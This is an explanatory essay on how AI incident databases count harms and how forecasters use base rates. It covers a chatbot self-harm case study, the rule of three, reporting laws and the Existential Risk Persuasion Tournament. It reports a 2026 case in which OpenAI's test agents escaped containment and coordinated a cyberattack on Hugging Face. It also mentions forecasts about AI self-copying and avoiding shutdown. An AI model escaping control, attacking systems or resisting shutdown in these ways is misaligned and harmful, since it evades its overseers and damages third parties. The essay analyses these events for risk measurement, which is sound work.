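Databases can count the same event very differently. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats this as one incident, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has at least six entries for it, from *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, to *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August.

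This is partly because the monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can mistake later articles about an old event for a new event. The window can't be the whole explanation, because two of the six entries have the same date, 28 July.

A forecaster could also count the agents involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The same event could therefore be counted as one incident, six entries or about 700 participating agents.

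The base rate depends just as much on the denominator. About 58% of the agents that communicated went on to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and at most a few percent of them were attackers. The first figure helps judge what agents do once they communicate, and the second helps judge how often a test of this kind produces an attacker.

Researchers who combine databases must first decide what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues counted each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. After removing hazards and merging duplicates across three databases, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Their rule is sensible for counting events, but it still gives the two scams equal weight.

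### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate every part of the formula for one harm. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and in 2025.

Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor, but many were not separate cases. Of the 12, only six were individual cases. Three described safety tests, and three were general accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. When the researchers removed general accounts and duplicates from the OECD matches, the 77 fell to three cases and the 8 to one.

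To measure exposure, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the US grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The harm estimate uses OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT's default models. It puts the share of undesirable responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

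| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations per exposed conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

The last row is a new calculation from the paper's figures. The sixfold rise in entries is the product of three changes: exposure tripled, harm per exposed conversation fell by almost half, and a harmful conversation became 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry. (The paper misprints the fall in harm per conversation as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.) The 3.6 is very rough because there were only two entries in 2024.

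These estimates assume, above all, that OpenAI's figures hold for every other company. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so an error in this assumption matters more in 2025. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI are a particular worry because they tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases. The estimates also assume that the 0.15% share, published in October 2025, was right for the whole period, and that user numbers grew linearly between the dates with known figures. A long conversation may count more than once.

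The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed 60% failure rate. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and all of it happened after July 2025. Those tests used challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may have been lower. But safeguards can weaken in very long conversations, and several of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

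Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. To test how sure they could be, they ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate might be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", where both exposure and harm per exposure rise. The error factors were rough guesses, so the decimal places mean little. Chatbots probably became safer per conversation, while the total number of harmful conversations probably went up.

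### Forecasting the log and forecasting the harm

A forecaster estimating how many incidents the AI Incident Database will add in 2027 can reasonably start from its past counts, because the same editors and sources will shape the new one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 for the next three months. The numbering implies 109 more for February to April 2026, and the batch of 148 that followed brings the total for the year to 466.

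The pace has picked up since. About 210 more numbers had appeared by mid-November, or roughly 60 a month, which would come to 720 over a full year. A forecast for 2027 could reasonably start from that figure, with a wide range on both sides, because one editor's decision to search another country's newspapers could change the count.

Estimating the chance that a particular use of AI causes harm requires not only the log but also estimates of exposure and of how many harms go unrecorded. Good data sometimes exist, as with self-driving cars, where regulators collect crash reports and companies publish the miles driven. Data on deliberate misuse are much worse, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and had to label both unclassifiable.

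### Harms with no recorded cases

Some harms haven't happened yet, or not in the system a forecaster cares about. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% bound on its probability per trial is about

3/n

If the chance of harm per use is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n. After 10,000 uses without harm, the bound is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. This is a ceiling rather than a best guess, but it is a useful warning because a million further uses at that rate would produce about 300 harms.

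The rule assumes that the next use is like the earlier ones, but AI systems change too fast to rely on that. Ten thousand safe uses of last year's model are weak evidence about a new model that can do far more. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect insurers' statistical models to lag behind as a result.

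The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Trout and colleagues note that more than 80% of deployments use models from three companies, so a single defect could cause failures in many places at once. If all 10,000 safe uses relied on three models, and each model either has the feared fault or lacks it, the number of independent trials is closer to three than to 10,000. The exact upper bound for three trials is 63%. The agents at OpenAI were also supposed to work separately, but treating them as independent trials would have been a serious mistake.

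Finally, a log can include a harm only if someone is able to detect it. OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face breach for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). A log may therefore contain no harms only because nobody was looking for them.

### What reporting laws will add

New laws will produce more incident reports, but the public will see few of them. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, and those involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for these bodies to combine or publish the reports, and consider the definition of a serious incident too narrow.

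The think tank cep argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that even the Hugging Face intrusion probably falls outside the Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so most of the scams, wrongful arrests and fake images in the incident databases won't qualify. Neither law requires individual reports to be published, but SB 53 provides for a yearly anonymized summary from 2027, which could give forecasters an official count of a few severe kinds of incident.

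These reporting duties don't cover how many people use a system, so they will do little to improve estimates of exposure. The self-harm estimate was possible only because OpenAI chose to publish the share of its users who showed signs of suicidal intent. As of May 2026, Google had published no such figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

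## Which reference class fits AI: the dispute and the forecasting record

Better incident data would help forecasters count AI harms, but they would still have to choose which past cases to include. In the earlier example of the prime minister, the starting estimate was about 12% if the forecaster counted all governments and 28% if they counted only minority governments, and both counts were correct. A single event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no amount of counting shows which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

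Forecasters can't settle which reference class to use by choosing the narrowest, because the narrowest contains only the event itself. Advanced AI has no record of its own, so they use the records of other things, and they choose very different ones.

| Reference class | The record | What it suggests about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Many have caused harm, but none has wiped out humanity | Extinction is very unlikely |
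| Failed doomsday predictions | Every predicted date for the end of humanity that has passed was wrong | Warnings about AI deserve little weight |
| Neolithic and industrial revolutions | Two in about 10,000 years, and both transformed work and society | Huge changes are rare, but humanity survives them |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents | Humanity is in serious danger |

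All four records have problems. A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to count it, so the doomsday record could only show failures. For the same reason, the record of new technologies could not include one that wiped out humanity. Two revolutions are too few to give a useful rate. The extinctions of large mammals all involve the same newcomer, humans, and the mammals did not design humans, whereas people are designing AI.

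People who favor different reference classes can argue indefinitely. One person says AI is a new technology and will spread slowly, like electricity. Another says it is more like a new species, and the first replies that people have always predicted the end of the world. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of old AI predictions, and others call this "reference class tennis". Each comparison may be partly right, but neither person has given a reason to prefer one class over another.

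### Are these base rates at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that many supposed base rates are only analogies. By his test, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. The evidence for base rates comes from much closer comparisons, such as predicting how late someone will buy Christmas presents this year from how late they were in previous years. The forecasting experiments don't support picking five historical events that turned out the same way and adding AI as a sixth.

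His test is useful, but AI can pass it too easily when the class is very broad. Matches, vaccines and nuclear reactors have so little in common that AI might not stand out among them. The extinctions that followed human arrival are much more alike, so AI clearly fails the test there. Another commenter in the same online discussion objected that similarity is a matter of degree. Even the Christmas forecaster has to decide whether to count the last ten years or every year since childhood.

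Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had started that discussion by proposing that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view". He had heard people use "outside view" for counting similar cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried most that people were applying the good reputation of base rates, which rests partly on the tournament evidence, to methods that the tournaments hadn't tested.

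Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied that in his experience people usually make clear which method they mean. He preferred to keep the term but say "an outside view", because there is always more than one. He also thought most methods on Kokotajlo's list were alike in relying on statistics or similar cases instead of a causal model. People often predict complex social events badly when they trust their own causal models, which are tempting because they let people show off what they know. The other commenter agreed that every method is open to motivated reasoning and doubted that reference classes are any worse than the alternatives.

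Garfinkel gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that human-level AI should arrive when computers reach human-level processing power, perhaps soon, because AI had matched insect intelligence at about the time computers matched the processing power of insect brains. He pointed out that researchers had been comparing AI to insects since at least 1990, and that one had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. That record is a good reason to distrust the comparison. But AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the people he criticised may have been closer to the truth about timing, even though their argument was weak.

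He also noted that Tetlock's forecasters had many classes to choose from on every question and still did well, which suggests that reference class tennis is a manageable problem. This is less reassuring for AI, because Tetlock's questions resolved fairly quickly, so his forecasters could learn which kinds of comparison worked. Forecasters can't get that feedback on questions about human extinction.

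### Combining classes and naming methods

One remedy is to use several classes and weight each by how closely it resembles the case:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is the probability based on one reference class, each w is that class's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of extinction this century is 0.1% based on the record of new technologies and 30% based on the arrival of a more capable species. One weights the species class at 1% and gets 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.4%. The other weights it at 10% and gets about 3.1%. These figures are invented, but they show how two people can agree on every base rate and still produce forecasts that differ nearly eightfold. Weighting makes the disagreement easier to see, but the forecaster still has to choose the weights by judgment.

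Trend extrapolation avoids some of the dispute over reference classes by projecting the past trend of a measured quantity, such as a test score or the cost of computing power, into the future. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether AI is more like electricity or a new species, but still has to choose which trend to extend and how far.

Kokotajlo's own remedy was for forecasters to name the method they used. Someone who says "I'm extending the last five years of test scores" or "this just sounds implausible to me" gives listeners something specific to question. Naming the method can't show which reference class is right, but it takes little effort and makes it harder to present a hunch as a count of past cases.

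### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether discussion could resolve such disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war and other risks. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably the wrong way round, because 88 superforecasters answered its questions on AI risk.)

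*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) with FRI's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. FRI offered prizes for good written explanations. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, it also rewarded participants for predicting others' answers to the long-run questions.

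The table gives each group's median probability of human extinction by 2100 from each cause. For AI, FRI counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events, such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups agreed on natural events, for which there is a long geological record. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply more worried about everything. The agreement also fits the idea that people agree when they share a base rate. But the ratio for nuclear war is almost as large as for AI, so the gap isn't unique to a technology with no track record. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research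 Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the gap may therefore come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

The teams' written rationales give limited support to the idea that different base rates caused the gap. Few teams mention a base rate in the passages Hadshar quotes. One team thought that killing nearly everyone was very unlikely even on "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but the passage gives no figure. Teams did use different records of past predictions, with sceptics citing AI experts whose bold forecasts had failed and more worried forecasters citing recent progress that had beaten predictions.

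Most of the other arguments were inside-view arguments about causes, such as whether an AI system could reach isolated tribes and would have any reason to, or whether people would give it control of critical systems because it was more efficient. However, the rationales were team summaries, and people don't always write down the assumptions they start from.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't explain much of the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered the survey.)

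### Other explanations for the gap

The groups may have differed because of who took part. In comments on FRI's announcement, one reader quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. These figures suggest that the experts were an unusual sample, but selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Three superforecasters declined because they didn't think the risks were real, which would have made those who took part more worried than the average superforecaster.

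People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Superforecasters and experts are probably less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this. Even a much smaller effect could matter when the disagreement is between 0.38% and 3%.

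Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the first could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger comes only with much more capable systems. Neither side changed the other's views much in four months.

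### A longer argument between 22 people

FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out what drove the disagreement about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This counts against the suggestion by some readers of the XPT results that the gap might persist because participants hadn't engaged enough with the arguments about AI.

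The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release as the reason. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, so the 20% doesn't represent what AI experts in general believe.

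Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Yael would move from 22.9% to 30.5% if the answer was yes and to 19.4% if it was no. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way. On average, the answer would shrink the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

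The project provides better evidence than the XPT rationales that the two sides started from different comparisons. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the sceptics put the date when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2450, and the concerned group put it at 2045.

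They disagreed less about whether AI would ever cause great harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

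Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The sceptics expected the danger to be spread over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. A base rate for the pace of change could explain much of that difference, but it explains less of their other disagreements, such as whether AI systems are likely to develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

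### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four AI questions. These include questions on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

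| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Yet over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public, but not a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the medians didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

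Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks are therefore a good reason to listen to them about benchmarks, but weak support for their 3% estimate of extinction risk.

AI progress was hard to predict partly because a base rate can describe levels or growth. Suppose the largest AI training run cost $10 million two years ago, $20 million last year and $40 million this year. A forecaster who looks at levels may consider $160 million far-fetched, because no run has ever cost more than $40 million. One who looks at growth will see the cost doubling every year and expect $160 million in two years. The two methods give nearly the same answer when a quantity barely changes, but in AI they quickly diverge. Similarly, no AI system had ever won gold at the Olympiad, but the systems were improving fast.

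Predicting growth isn't always the safer choice. The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Test scores also can't rise above 100%. A forecaster has to judge whether growth will continue, and that usually requires an inside view.

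The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

The XPT also asked when "advanced AI", which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist. The experts forecast 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, so the tournament can't show how their views changed as AI advanced after that. FRI now tracks changes in forecasts with a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and FRI published its fifth round in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.
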